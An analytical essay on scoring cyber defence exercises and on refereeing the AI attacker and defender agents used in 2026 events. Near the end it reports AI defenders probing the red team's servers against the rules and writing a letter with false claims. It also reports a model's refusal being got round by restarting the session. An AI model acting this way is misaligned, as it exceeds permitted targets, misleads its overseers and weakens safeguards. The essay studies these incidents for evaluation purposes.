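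The same problem arises in contests between automated systems. DARPA, a US military research agency, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which such systems found and repaired software flaws. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) lists three ways a system could lose availability there. An opponent could break the service, the system's own repair could damage it, or the service could be offline while the system installed the repair. The defender caused the last two, although it would not have needed a repair if nobody had been attacking.

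When students switch off a mail server because they have found an intruder on it, they cause the outage, but the intruder gave them a good reason. An organiser who wants to measure attackers should count such shutdowns separately from both direct damage and shutdowns where no intruder was present. The latter are false alarms, for which the attacker deserves little or no credit.

### Dividing the blame

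Suppose a mail server with a weight of 1,000 is down for 96 minutes in Locked Shields, and the defending team loses 499 points under the old curve. An attacker crashed the server for 20 minutes, the defenders kept it off for 50 while they looked for the intruder, a wrong setting caused 16 minutes of downtime, and a faulty router caused the other 10.

Under this formula, the attacker's share of the 499 lost points depends on the order in which the outages are counted. If the attacker's 20 minutes had been the only outage, the defenders would have lost 134 points. Counted after the other 76 minutes, the same 20 minutes add only 78. Total downtime is the same in any order, so an organiser should assign causes to minutes and use the curve only to rank the defenders.

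Bonuses for infrastructure faults can restore a fair result for the blue team, but someone studying the attacker also needs to remove the router's ten-minute outage from the attack data. The scoring system also creates small gaps. In Locked Shields, it had to stop for seven or eight seconds every time it changed its addresses.

Pihelgas proposed comparing the scoring log with the red team's reports. If a service fails soon after the attackers report a successful attack, the attack probably caused the outage. If an attack fails because the service was already down, the failure may not reflect the defenders' skill, and it should not count as an ordinary failure for the attackers either. In 2019 the organisers still had to make this comparison by hand. They would also need a record of what the defenders changed and when, since either side could have caused a shutdown one minute after an attack.

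### Intruders who break nothing

Attackers can make progress without reducing uptime. They often spend the first part of an exercise quietly securing their access before they touch anything that affects the score. *MICE* (Saldanha, Vinlove and Mache, 2019) criticises CCDC's reliance on uptime because uptime cannot show whether someone is inside the network during this phase.

One proposal is to have players run small programs, called mice, on the machines they control. Each mouse repeatedly solves a mathematical puzzle that takes about a million attempts on average, and sends each solution to the scoreboard. The attackers' score rises for as long as they keep a mouse running on a defender's machine, even if they do no damage.

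Unlike an uptime check or a single stolen token, this measures how long an intruder keeps access. But it also rewards control of fast computers, so a powerful test machine could earn more than a slow payroll server. Most mice are easy to find by listing running programs, which Saldanha and colleagues considered useful for teaching because it gives defenders something to look for. In a test of a stealthy attacker, this would be a problem because defenders might find the mouse when they would otherwise have missed the intruder.

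## Weighing availability against intrusion

A blue team that switches off its mail server gives up availability points for a better chance of keeping its messages private. Organisers decide how many points availability and confidentiality are each worth, and their weightings have differed widely.

### Four scoring schemes

In 2022, Locked Shields weighted uptime and attacks equally in the total score to discourage teams from taking their systems offline. A team that unplugs everything can therefore at best tie with one that keeps every service running but falls to every attack. The organisers choose the weights each year, according to *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises*, so later editions may differ.

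NSA ranked the CDX schools on confidentiality, integrity, availability, usability and separate challenges, such as analysing malware. In 2017 the weights appear to have been 30 per cent for availability, 30 per cent for confidentiality and integrity together, 10 per cent for usability and 30 per cent for the challenges. With those weights, a school that unplugged its network would have given up the 40 per cent for availability and usability to protect the 30 per cent for confidentiality and integrity. Availability also mattered in 2016, when West Point won through its availability score.

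At the Northeast regional of CCDC, half of the points come from systems and half from injects, and the red team can take away up to half of the possible total. The Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense League (NECCDL) lists these weights both in its 2026 rules and on its scoring page. In theory, a team that unplugged everything but completed every inject would finish with half of the points, the same as a team that kept everything running, completed every inject and lost the maximum to the red team. In practice, the unplugged team would do much worse because many injects need working systems.

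Student teams attack each other in the live-fire event of the NSA Cyber Exercise (NCX), the successor to CDX. The event's rulebook, *Rules of Engagement*, is undated but probably dates from 2018 or later, since NSA (2018) scheduled the first NCX for 19 to 21 March 2018. A central server delivers pieces of fictional intelligence to each team's services at random times. If a service is down when a delivery arrives, the team loses 150 points. If a rival steals the delivery, the team loses 100 points, but it loses no more for further thefts of the same piece.

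| Scheme | Keeping services up | Resisting intrusion | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked Shields, 2022 | Same total as attacks | Same total as uptime | Forensics, reports, legal and media work |
| CDX, 2017 (apparent weights) | 30%, plus 10% for usability | 30% | 30% for challenges |
| Northeast CCDC regional, 2026 | 50% | Deduction of up to 50% | 50% for injects |
| NCX Live Fire, probably 2018 or later | 150 points lost per missed delivery | 100 points lost per stolen delivery | Two-thirds of the score, for challenges and for attacking |

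In NCX, even a certain theft loses a defender fewer points than a missed delivery, so on penalties alone a defender should never take a service offline. But the attacking team also gains up to 100 points from a theft, which matters if that team is a close rival. Defence and attack each make up a third of the final score, and the organisers scale each against the best team's result.

Suppose the best defender has 9,000 points, the starting total for every team, and the best attacker has 5,000. A missed delivery then lowers a team's final score by about 0.56 percentage points. A theft lowers it by 0.37 and raises the thief's by 0.67, so the thief gains 1.04 on the victim. If taking the service offline means missing one delivery and preventing one theft, a team worried only about that rival should do it when theft is more than about 54 per cent likely. Under the rulebook, the thief's reward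 falls by 10 points for each further theft from the same service, down to 20, so the case for taking it offline weakens as the thefts continue.

### When should a defender pull a service?

Suppose students in Locked Shields think an intruder is about to take over a service worth 1,000 points, and that turning it off for 48 minutes would prevent this. That is 5 per cent of a 16-hour exercise. Under the curve that Locked Shields used before 2021, a service with 95 per cent uptime kept 708 points, so the shutdown costs 292. If the compromise would cost 500 points, a figure chosen for illustration, the shutdown pays when:

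Chance of compromise × 500 > 292

The students should therefore take the service offline only if they think a compromise is more than about 58 per cent likely. If the organisers deducted points at a constant rate, the same 48 minutes would cost 50 points, and the threshold would fall to 10 per cent. Students who put the risk at 30 per cent should leave the service on under the original curve but turn it off under the constant rate.

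The threshold also depends on how much downtime the service has already had. The table gives the lowest chance of compromise at which taking the service offline for another 48 minutes would be worthwhile. The example S-curve is again steepest at 80 per cent uptime.

| Uptime without the shutdown | Locked Shields before 2021 | Example S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58% | 6% | 10% |
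| 80% | 15% | 47% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | Under 1% | 10% |

The 2021 change replaced a curve that heavily penalized the first outage with an S-curve that penalizes a short outage only lightly. This gave students a reason to take a working service offline sooner, if they recognized the advantage during an attack.

Even when a compromise is certain, it justifies only limited downtime. To save 500 points, students could keep a previously healthy service off for about an hour and a half under the old curve, a little over three hours under the S-curve, or eight hours under the straight line before the downtime lost them more than that.

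These figures assume that the shutdown keeps the intruder out. If the intruder regains access in half of cases after the service returns, the expected saving is at most 250 points. The shutdown could then never save more points than it lost under the old curve, and the threshold under the straight line would double to 20 per cent.

A refund from the referee, which CDX allowed for containing an attack, has the opposite effect. If students could rely on getting the 292 points back whenever the threat was real, they would lose them only on a false alarm, and the threshold would fall from 58 to 37 per cent.

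Although unplugging the whole network was a bad strategy in CDX, students could gain by unplugging one server for an afternoon to protect its token. CDX apparently gave availability the same weight as confidentiality and integrity, and one stolen server token lowered a school's average for confidentiality and integrity by about 1.9 percentage points. Suppose mail was one of ten required services and the others all worked. With about 30 daytime hours of play, an hour without mail would have lowered the daytime average by 0.33 points. Daytime made up 80 per cent of the availability score, so that score would have fallen by about 0.27 points. Ignoring usability and any penalty from the white cell, students could have kept mail off for about seven daytime hours before they lost more points than one stolen token would have taken away.

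A low threshold also lets attackers cause outages without breaking in. If defenders will take a server offline at a 10 per cent risk of intrusion, the red team only has to generate enough suspicious activity to make a successful intrusion look 10 per cent likely.

How organisers present the points may also affect whether a team takes a server offline. NCX teams start with 9,000 defence points and lose them, while teams at the Northeast regional start with none and earn them by passing checks. An organiser can make the two systems mathematically equivalent, but *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* cites research suggesting that people are more motivated by losses than by gains. A student who would lose points may therefore be slower to take a server offline than one who would only stop earning them.

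CDX also offered a more direct trade, apparently in 2017. According to Federal News Network's *NSA gives military students a leg up on cyber with real-time exercise*, teams hit by ransomware could give up points to get out of it or try to fix it. A team that tried to fix it would keep the points if it succeeded, but risked losing hours of availability if it failed.

A company has to weigh these decisions in money. In *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, Iannacone and Bridges (2019) proposed scoring defences the same way, by adding up the dollar costs of equipment, staff time and attacks. Suppose an hour without email costs a firm $2,000 and a stolen mailbox costs $100,000. Shutting email down for an hour to prevent the theft is then worthwhile if the risk of theft is above 2 per cent, far below the 58 per cent threshold in the Locked Shields example.

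Using dollars makes the assumptions easier to debate, but someone still has to estimate the values. Iannacone and Bridges concede that accurate values, such as the maximum cost of an attack, are hard to find, so they test which inputs change the result most. This shows users where better estimates would help. Exercise organisers could test their scoring weights in the same way.

### Different teams with the same total

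Similar total scores can hide large differences between teams. Of the three Locked Shields teams with similar scores, two were better at keeping services up and the third was better at containing attacks. A power company might prefer to hire either of the first two, while a law firm guarding its clients' secrets might prefer the third.

The tie also depends on the weights. Suppose one team scores 80 out of 100 for uptime and 40 for stopping attacks, and another scores 40 and 80. With equal weights, both get 60. If the organisers give uptime 60 per cent of the weight, the first team wins by 64 to 56, and if they give stopping attacks 60 per cent, the second wins by the same margin. Publishing the ranking under several plausible weights would show which places stay the same.

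The same problem affects comparisons between attackers. If these two teams had faced different AI attackers, one attacker might have copied most of the files on a network that stayed up, while the other stole little because the defenders kept switching systems off. The teams' equal totals might still suggest that the attackers were equally good.

### Playing to the score

In April 2017, the NSA reported that CDX students paid close attention to the rules and tried to "push those boundaries" to their advantage. Once points depend on a measurement, people look for the easiest way to improve it, even if that defeats the purpose of measuring. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

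In CCDC, people call such shortcuts "cheese". Some make a server look healthy when it is not. Others do keep intruders out but have drawbacks that the scoring may miss. The table gives examples and ways for organisers to respond.

| Shortcut | Why it can pay | A possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring servers to a clean copy every hour | Removes intruders without any investigation | Charge for restores, and have users look for their missing emails |
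| Removing the browser, email and office software from workstations | Leaves intruders fewer ways in, and checks often focus on servers | Have simulated users do ordinary work |
| Blocking all outgoing traffic | Makes it harder for intruders to send data out | Test web browsing, outgoing mail and software updates |
| Turning off scheduled tasks | Removes a place where intruders hide programs | Include a service whose disk fills up without routine cleaning |
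| Swapping the supplied servers for ready-made ones at the start | Avoids having to find the weaknesses in the originals | Penalise early outages more, and ask for evidence from the original machines |
| Giving all users one password and changing it constantly | Makes stolen passwords expire quickly | Log in as individual users with their own passwords |
| Handing in generic policies for injects | Earns marks for little work | Ask about details of the team's own network |

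Some of these steps are sensible in other circumstances. A company may well restore a server after a confirmed break-in, but it would not do so every hour and lose its customers' latest orders. A fair test is whether a competent administrator would do the same in a similar business, and whether staff and administrators could still work afterwards.

The Northeast regional has charged teams increasing numbers of points for repeated restores. In 2026 each team had 1,000 points to spend on technical help, and the base charge for a server rebuild was 30. The Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense League multiplied the charge for each paid request by the next number in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the previous two. The first two rebuilds therefore took 30 points each, followed by 60, 90, 150, 240 and 390. Seven rebuilds would use 990 points, and an eighth would take another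 630. Teams also got no points back for the checks they missed while a server was down.

A team can still afford a couple of rebuilds after serious mistakes, but hourly restores would soon exhaust its budget. The multiplier also applies to other paid help, so a team that needs several password resets early on will pay more to rebuild a server later.

These shortcuts can make an attacker look less capable than it is. If defenders restore a server every hour, an attacker has to break in again every hour to keep its access. A company that restored its servers only after finding an intruder would not create that obstacle.

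### AI agents in 23 matches

In October 2025, *Cybersecurity AI* reported an experiment in which AI agents attacked and defended, and had to keep services running. The researchers ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, an online platform for practising hacking. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's. The defender began with full administrative control, and the attacker had only a network address.

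Each match lasted 15 minutes. A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for availability. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

Twelve matches were draws, most often because neither team captured a flag and both kept full availability. The researchers attribute three of the 11 wins to captured flags, but in two of those both teams had captured a flag for the same number of points, so availability decided ten of the 11 wins. One team found and patched a weakness but lost 171 to 200 to a team that had done neither. In another match, the only team to break in captured no flag and lost 167 to 200.

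The researchers then compared how often the agents succeeded at attack and defence. With two teams in each match, there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

| Definition of success | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gained access to the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defender patched at least one weakness | 25 | 54.3% |
| The defender patched a weakness and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
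| The defender did both and no intruder got in | 7 | 15.2% |

By the loosest definition of success, defenders were almost twice as successful as attackers, a statistically significant difference. But a defender could meet that definition by fixing one weakness, even if it left another open or broke the website. Fourteen of the 25 teams that patched something failed to keep full availability. The agents often changed settings unrelated to the weakness, such as those for remote login. The defenders' lead disappeared once the researchers required full availability.

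When full availability was required, attackers were ahead by 4 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. Twenty-three matches were too few to distinguish a tie from a sizeable advantage for either side, so the result does not show that attack and defence were equally hard.

The strictest definition also fails a defender that patched nothing, even if no intruder got in and every service stayed up. In the match results, 18 of the 46 teams kept full availability and had no intruder, and 11 of those 18 had patched nothing. Judged by outcome alone, defenders succeeded 39 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for attackers. Some of the successful defenders may have faced an attacker that did very little. The researchers had no list of the weaknesses on each machine, so they could not always tell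 whether the defence had stopped an attack or the attacker had missed an opening.

The experiment has other limits. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, partly because the software had trouble setting up connections from machines it had broken into. Fifteen minutes left little time for multi-stage attacks. No human defended a machine, so the results do not show how the agents would fare against a person. Alias Robotics, whose staff took part in the research, develops the software that ran the agents, and the researchers ended by urging defenders to adopt it.

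### Have newer models changed the result?

Hack The Box closed this type of match in June 2025, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Alias Robotics built ten machines for *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, also from October 2025, and ran 20-minute matches on them. Against GPT-5, its own model won on two machines, tied on four and lost on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, tied on five and lost on two. Services often failed in these matches too.

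Uptime counted for more there than it had on Hack The Box. A service that passed its check every minute could earn about 260 points in 20 minutes, compared with 300 for capturing both flags on the opponent's machine. A defender who switched a service off for eight minutes would give up 104 points, before any penalty for the outage, while an opponent would gain 100 from an ordinary user's flag.

A January 2026 paper from the same group, also called *Cybersecurity AI*, includes 44 attempts by an AI attacker to break into one practice machine within 40 minutes. The attacker succeeded in two of 15 attempts without strategic guidance and in six of 14 when a language model summarised the best routes for it. The samples are so small that the difference could be due to chance, and there was no defender to weigh a shutdown against a break-in. No outside group appears to have repeated the 23-match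 experiment with 2026 models.

Defensive AI has improved a great deal since then. By November 2026, agents could find, confirm and patch weaknesses in real software without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI research on software vulnerabilities. In OpenAI's Defense Factory, which patches software for partner organisations, 0.53 per cent of fixes were rolled back.

That figure is not directly comparable to the 14 of 25 teams that lost availability in 2025. A fix that nobody rolls back can still interrupt a service briefly, and the agents in 2025 had only 15 minutes. Still, the newer systems seem much less likely to break the software they are repairing, and such breakage was the main reason the defenders' lead vanished. In an experiment with current models, defenders might keep more of that lead, unless attackers have improved just as much.

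Testing this would require attackers and defenders to work against each other. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders in tests of AI attackers, but warns that such tests are much more complex and expensive. CCDC's western regional offered one such setting in March 2026, when 30 to 40 Claude agents defended the same infrastructure as the student teams, according to qweary.

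## How AI attackers have been refereed and scored

At CCDC's western regional final on 27 and 28 March 2026, Anthropic's AI agents defended one of the nine networks, and a member of the red team attacked with a group of Claude agents. Attackers also used AI agents at the CCDC national final in April, at the Russian exercise Standoff in October and at NATO's Crossed Swords in November. None of the organisers appears to have published a score for an AI attacker, so the evidence comes from the defenders' results, press reports and the attackers' own accounts.

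| Event, 2026 | Who attacked | Human control | Rules that mattered | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western regional CCDC, March | About 30 people, some with Claude agents | People chose targets and goals | AI defenders did not have to protect some hardware | Defenders' services, injects and losses to the red team |
| National CCDC final, April | About 30 people, several directing agents | People set tasks and watched for mistakes | Some attackers worked on only one team | Defenders' services, injects and losses to the red team |
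| Standoff, October | People and AI agents | Agents planned their own next steps | Defenders had to say who or what had attacked | Defenders' investigations |
| Crossed Swords, November | Participants who built agents | Organisers stressed human oversight | No public detail | No public score |

### One attacker, 30 findings

*Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026) gives the fullest account of an AI attacker in a live exercise. Swarnam is a set of specialised Claude agents that qweary had finished building about three weeks earlier. Its user names a team and a machine, describes the goal as vaguely or precisely as they like, and decides how much the agents may do alone. Some of its attacks needed only a default password to succeed. In others, the agents found their own route, breaking into another machine to reach the one qweary had named.

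On the first day qweary filed more than 30 findings, when 5 to 10 had been a good total at earlier events. More than the tool had changed, though. The organisers had nearly doubled the number of scored services since earlier events that season, and qweary, who was in a first year of red team work, had more experience by March. The teams also defended the same infrastructure, so a single weakness could have produced up to nine findings, and four shared weaknesses could have produced 36. The total shows how much one person could file with the tool, but because qweary does not break it down, it is unclear how many different ways in the agents found.

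Eight advanced students also volunteered as attackers, and four of them used Swarnam. Qweary calls the difference between people with and without the tool "immense" but gives no figures for the students. The students were split informally, and the two groups did not stay separate. Qweary handed access to teammates throughout the event, so a student without the tool may have used a password that it had found. A random split could have shown something even with so few students. There are 70 ways to pick four people from eight, so if the tool made no difference, its users would take the top four places by luck only once in 70 tries.

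Anthropic wanted to study how both sides used Claude, so the accounts it paid for went through a proxy that logged what users asked and what Claude replied. The log is missing some of the red team's work behind the 30 findings. The proxy worked badly at first, and the attackers connected to Claude directly for part of the first day. Qweary also ran a second copy of the tool through a personal account.

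Qweary has an interest in the result because he or she built the tool, asked Anthropic to sponsor the red team's use of Claude, and hoped to move from locksmithing into a security job. The post does report refusals, connection failures and students who struggled with the tool, which a purely promotional account would probably omit. Neither the organisers nor Anthropic seems to have published anything that confirms the figures.

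### The AI defenders' fifth place

Anthropic's defending agents came fifth of nine at the regional. According to Anthropic, they had come sixth of nine at the same event a year earlier. A gain of one place is too small to show that the agents had improved, because the opponents and the network had changed.

The agents also had an easier network to defend than the students did. They had no camera, thermal printer or industrial control panel, because their setup could not connect to physical hardware. On the second day, attackers repeatedly set off the lights and sirens on the students' panels, and some teams unplugged theirs and accepted the lost points. Anthropic gave each student team $100 of Claude usage, so the ranking compares agents working mostly alone with people who could ask the same company's model for advice.

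The agents' fifth place also doesn't show how uneven their performance was. They trailed most of the student teams on uptime and on points lost to the red team. qweary believes they answered more injects than all the other teams combined, but the staff who graded the injects judged more than half of the agents' answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete. An attacker who looked only at the overall ranking would underestimate how well attacks on this team had worked.

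One of those attacks would be hard for any referee to score. After the agents printed a boastful letter to the red team, the attackers replied with a hint that some of the agents' services and files were compromised. Another attacker then knocked out the agents' router. When it came back, the agents began restoring services but then switched them off again, apparently to remove intruders. Qweary attributes the shutdowns to the message, which is plausible, but the router failure just before them may have contributed. The loss in uptime score would be the same either way. A referee who wanted to credit the deception would need the agents' logs to see what reason they gave for each shutdown.

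### Two attackers for one team

At the national final, seven of the roughly 30 attackers worked from a Las Vegas hotel suite. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a republished New York Times report, describes how some of them used AI agents. Dan Borges, a security engineer, had agents plant malicious software on several dozen machines while he planned the next stage. David Cowen and Evan Anderson asked Claude to organise and carry out whole attacks, and sometimes went out for food while it worked.

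Cowen and Anderson attacked only the AI team, which had up to 32 agents and little help from Anthropic's staff. The AI team finished seventh of 11. UT San Antonio reported that the host university's students finished sixth.

Under CDX's equal-treatment rule, the pair would have had to try their techniques on every team. The national final worked differently for at least some student teams too. Qweary joined a group ordered to attack one of the strongest. Dividing about 30 attackers evenly among 11 teams would give each team 2.7, so two was not unusually many. But two veterans with a lot of AI help may be much more dangerous, or less, than the group assigned to the sixth-place team. Nobody can separate the defenders' skill from the attackers' when each team faces different people. Rotating the attackers between teams would have helped.

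In a 2025 qualifier for the western regional, the red team targeted Claude less aggressively than it did the human teams, according to Anthropic, and Claude came tenth of 28. That result is not directly comparable with seventh place in 2026, when two professionals gave the attack their full attention.

The New York Times concluded that AI systems could not yet match experienced security professionals or the country's best students. Seventh place is reasonable evidence about defence in April 2026, though companies have released stronger models since. It is weak evidence about attack, because no AI attacker competed without human direction and nobody reported how a similar group did without AI. Experienced attackers did, however, find agents useful enough to rely on during the live final.

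### Standoff scored the investigators

Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, ran a one-day Standoff exercise at an industry forum in October. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* that teams from banks, retailers, government and other sectors spent eight hours investigating attacks. Some attacks came from people and others from AI agents, which can choose their own tools, read the output and plan the next step. The teams had to trace each attack from the point of entry to its goal and determine whether a person or an agent had carried it out.

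All the points went to the investigators. The organisers considered technical accuracy and the possible harm to a business. They put more weight on complete evidence for a leak of personal data and on speed for disrupted equipment. The winning team, NullSec, preserved the most profit for the imaginary company.

These scores could not have shown how good the AI attackers were, even if the organisers had published them for each attack. Investigators might struggle to reconstruct an intrusion because the agent covered its tracks well, or because it left a confusing trail of hundreds of pointless actions.

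beCloud, a cloud provider, won a prize for identifying the source of attacks most accurately. Antipov gives no accuracy figure. If half the attacks came from agents, a team that guessed would be right about half the time, so the best team could have been almost always right or only slightly better than a coin toss.

Positive Technologies also had a product in the exercise, its automated investigation system MaxPatrol O2. The system worked on the incidents alongside the human teams, but the company published no comparable score or place for it. One of Standoff's stated purposes is to test the company's own products, according to SecurityLab's *Исторический блэкаут и проверка цифровой копии «Вкусно — и точка»*, a post on the company's blog. The company had also started promoting AI opponents. *Хакеры-роботы против живых защитников* (Antipov, 2026) describes its August launch of a training range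 where AI attackers choose their own path. CNews' *Positive Technologies и beCloud запустят онлайн-полигон Standoff Defend в Белоруссии* (2026) reports that, seven weeks after the October exercise, Positive Technologies and beCloud announced plans to expand its online training range in Belarus. beCloud may well have deserved its prize, but an outside judge would have been better placed to award it.

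The main Standoff exercise already has a more useful measure of attackers, the number of "critical events" they cause. That summer, 23 attacking teams caused 245, or about 11 each, and two of them blacked out the whole simulated power system. The organisers could count these events separately for people and agents given the same amount of time. A September trial by Standoff 365 and CyberED did count what agents achieved, and 33 of 310, just under 11 per cent, finished a full training attack. Antipov treats this as a sign of the technology's limits. It could also reflect how people had set the agents up, and the count alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

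### Agents without a scoreboard

Participants in Crossed Swords play the attackers. The 2026 exercise ran in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries, according to Teige's *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill* (2026). They built, deployed and evaluated agents using OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which gives vetted defenders access to AI for authorised security work. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) reports that the exercise emphasised human oversight.

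Participants built the agents as part of their training and evaluated them, but no success rates or scores seem to have become public. The exercise therefore supports only the conclusion that military operators could build and use agents within a few days. OpenAI had a commercial reason to publicise its part. On 17 November it published *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, about supplying models to NATO.

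The director of the previous year's exercise, Dall (2025), noted in the slides *Crossed Swords and AI* that AI could produce in seconds what would take people several hours, but that an expert had to check the output for errors and gaps. If agents work that fast during an exercise, the white cell will need experts who can check claims at a similar pace.

### Other trials in 2026

Agents also helped the attackers at CCDC's northeastern regional. In the shout-outs of NECCDC's *Regionals Debrief* (2026), the red team named Claude its "MVP". The award was partly a joke, but the team's ten members had a combined 70 years of experience at the event, so their good opinion is some evidence that the tool was useful. At Locked Shields, a research team has tested AI agents for defence, according to the software company Dynatrace.

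The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks that testers can reuse. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed the institute's hardest range in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*.

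Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate from about 74 to 100 per cent. The result is still much clearer than that of any of the four exercises, because the institute repeated the same task and reported time and cost. Comparing it with a live exercise would require knowing what defenders, if any, did during the 12 attempts.

### Was it the person or the agent?

While Cowen was at lunch during the national final, one of his agents noticed that the defenders had installed new software. It looked up the default password, broke in and shared the password with the other agents. Cowen had not chosen the weakness or told the agent to use it. But he and Anderson had picked the tasks beforehand, and they normally watched the agents closely for mistakes.

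A referee could sort findings by what the person decided.

| What the person decided | What the agents did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The target and the method | Repeated the work on many machines | Borges planting software on several dozen machines |
| The target and the goal | Found a way to reach it | Qweary's more complicated attacks |
| The general task | Noticed an opening and used it | Cowen's agents during lunch |

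The first kind of finding mostly shows speed, and the last is the best evidence that an agent can attack without help, so a combined total would not measure either. To separate the kinds afterwards, the white cell would need a timed record of every instruction the person gave, as well as a record of the agents' actions.

Some findings have more than two contributors. Qweary gave teammates access that Swarnam had recorded. Qweary also finished attacks that others had begun. If Swarnam found a password and a teammate used it to take over a server, the finding might be listed under only the teammate's name. A tally by person would then give the agents too little credit, but counting everything Swarnam had touched would give them too much.

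Comparing people who use AI with people who do not can also mislead. In a 2026 contest run by Hack The Box, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). Most of these teams were already strong, so their high rankings do not show that the agents helped them. Hack The Box's chief executive, Haris Pylarinos, took the result to mean that human skill was becoming more important. His company trains people to hack, so it benefits from that conclusion, and the same selection problem weakens it as much as the opposite conclusion.

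A fairer test would compare people alone, agents alone, and people with agents on similar tasks. The difference between people with agents and people alone would show how much the agents added. The results for agents alone would show how much of the work needed a person. The informal split at the western regional came close to part of this design, and the organisers could have recorded each student's findings with little effort.

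### Checking what an agent writes

Agents can write a convincing report about something that did not happen. In their letter at the western regional, the AI defenders claimed to have found the server from which the red team controlled its malware, but qweary says they had the wrong address. The defenders also boasted of catching an account called svc_backup, which was real, but qweary had planted it to distract them from better-hidden access.

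An AI attacker could make the same kinds of mistake. It might report a takeover because a command produced the expected output, even though the command ran on the wrong machine. It might also report control of a decoy, believing it to be real. CCDC's written findings are more vulnerable to these mistakes than CDX's tokens, because an agent cannot guess the contents of a token it has never read.

A log of the conversation between an agent and its model shows which command the agent chose to run, but not whether the command reached the target and worked.

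Swarnam can write its own report at the end of an event, with sections on how well each technique worked, how often the defenders detected it and how quickly they repaired the damage. The report is useful to researchers, but an attacker cannot observe detection directly. If its connection drops, the defenders may have found it, or may have restarted the machine for another reason. Only the defenders' records can show which happened, and the agents may not have access to them.

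Referees should apply these checks just as strictly to people. qweary's 30 findings could include human errors, and professional attackers also misread what they see. With agents, however, a polished report no longer suggests that its author spent an hour checking it.

### Findings that arrive faster than rulings

At the western regional, the gold team ran scoring and logistics with the white team. After the first day, the head of the gold team told the red team to submit only findings that were new, creative or particularly damaging. Qweary attributes this to the number of findings the tool had helped produce. The restriction kept the event manageable but changed what the score measured. A team that still had a default password on the second day might lose no further points for it. The count of findings also no longer reflected an attacker's skill at finding ordinary weaknesses quickly,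 which AI agents are good at.

If a referee needs ten minutes to check a finding, checking 30 takes five hours. Thirty attackers filing at qweary's rate of 30 findings a day would produce 900 a day, enough to occupy 19 referees for eight hours each. CDX's ticket procedure, which required two leads to approve every score change, would have failed at a much lower volume.

Software could remove some duplicates, for example by grouping findings of the same weakness on different networks. Referees could then check each weakness once and use tokens or logs to confirm which teams had it. They could check a random sample of the remaining findings. If they rejected 6 of 60 findings sampled from 900, the error rate for the whole set would probably lie between 5 and 20 per cent. Sampling would be good enough for estimating what an attacker had achieved, but unfair for ranking students, because a team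 could lose points to a false claim that nobody had checked.

Speed also makes it easier to treat teams unequally. The red team's leader sometimes wanted more or less pressure on particular teams, and qweary could adjust the attacks almost at once. This is sensible in an educational contest, but a team's losses then partly reflect how much pressure the leader chose to put on it. The white cell would have to log each request to account for this later.

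Attackers can hit several teams at once without AI agents. At the same event, a veteran attacker used an ordinary script to set off the control panels of all the teams that had not unplugged them. A referee can understand such a script by reading it, because it does the same thing each time. Agents working in parallel may take different routes through each network, in which case the referee has to reconstruct each route.

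### Refusals and broken tools

During the western regional, one copy of Swarnam began refusing every attack. Qweary ended the session and started another with the same instructions, which worked. Some students, less used to redirecting an AI when it misbehaved, fell back on simpler attacks or their personal accounts.

The tool also worked more slowly than its design suggested. Its specialised agents could not operate the attack software themselves, so a coordinating agent had to run their commands one at a time. The version that used Anthropic's sponsored access did not load its instruction files automatically, which made it less effective than the version on qweary's own account.

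A score meant to show how the attacker did on the day should count all of these problems, while one meant to show what the model can do should separate out the event's own faults. Suppose an agent makes 40 attempts. It succeeds in 10 and refuses 5, and a faulty proxy ruins another 5.

| Attempts counted | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 35, without the proxy faults | 10 | 29% |
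| 30, without the proxy faults or refusals | 10 | 33% |

A real attacker would not have the organisers' proxy, so there is a good case for leaving out its faults. Leaving out refusals would hide the effect of a safeguard, because the developer built them in to stop misuse and a criminal using the same model might also encounter them. But a refusal that disappears when someone restarts the session offers much less protection than one that persists, so the white cell should record how long each refusal lasted and what the person did next.

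Faults can change a result considerably. In a 2025 contest between AI systems and people, an Anthropic researcher started Claude 32 minutes late, and it came 30th of 161. Anthropic calculated that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time. In one of its 2025 CCDC entries, Claude never managed to log in to a server that showed visitors an animated aquarium. The animation filled the agent's working memory, and it lost track of its task after summarising what it had seen.

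The late start was a human mistake that better organisation would have prevented, so it makes sense to correct for it. The aquarium animation exposed a weakness in the AI defender itself. An intruder could have come across the same animation on a company's server, so a fair score should include the failure.

### Agents that leave their permitted targets

After exchanging messages with the red team, the AI defenders at the western regional broke the rule against striking back by scanning and probing the attackers' servers. Qweary complained, and the organisers talked to the AI team about the rules, but Qweary mentions no penalty. CCDC's rules allow disqualification for attacks outside a team's own network, so a student who did the same would have taken a serious risk.

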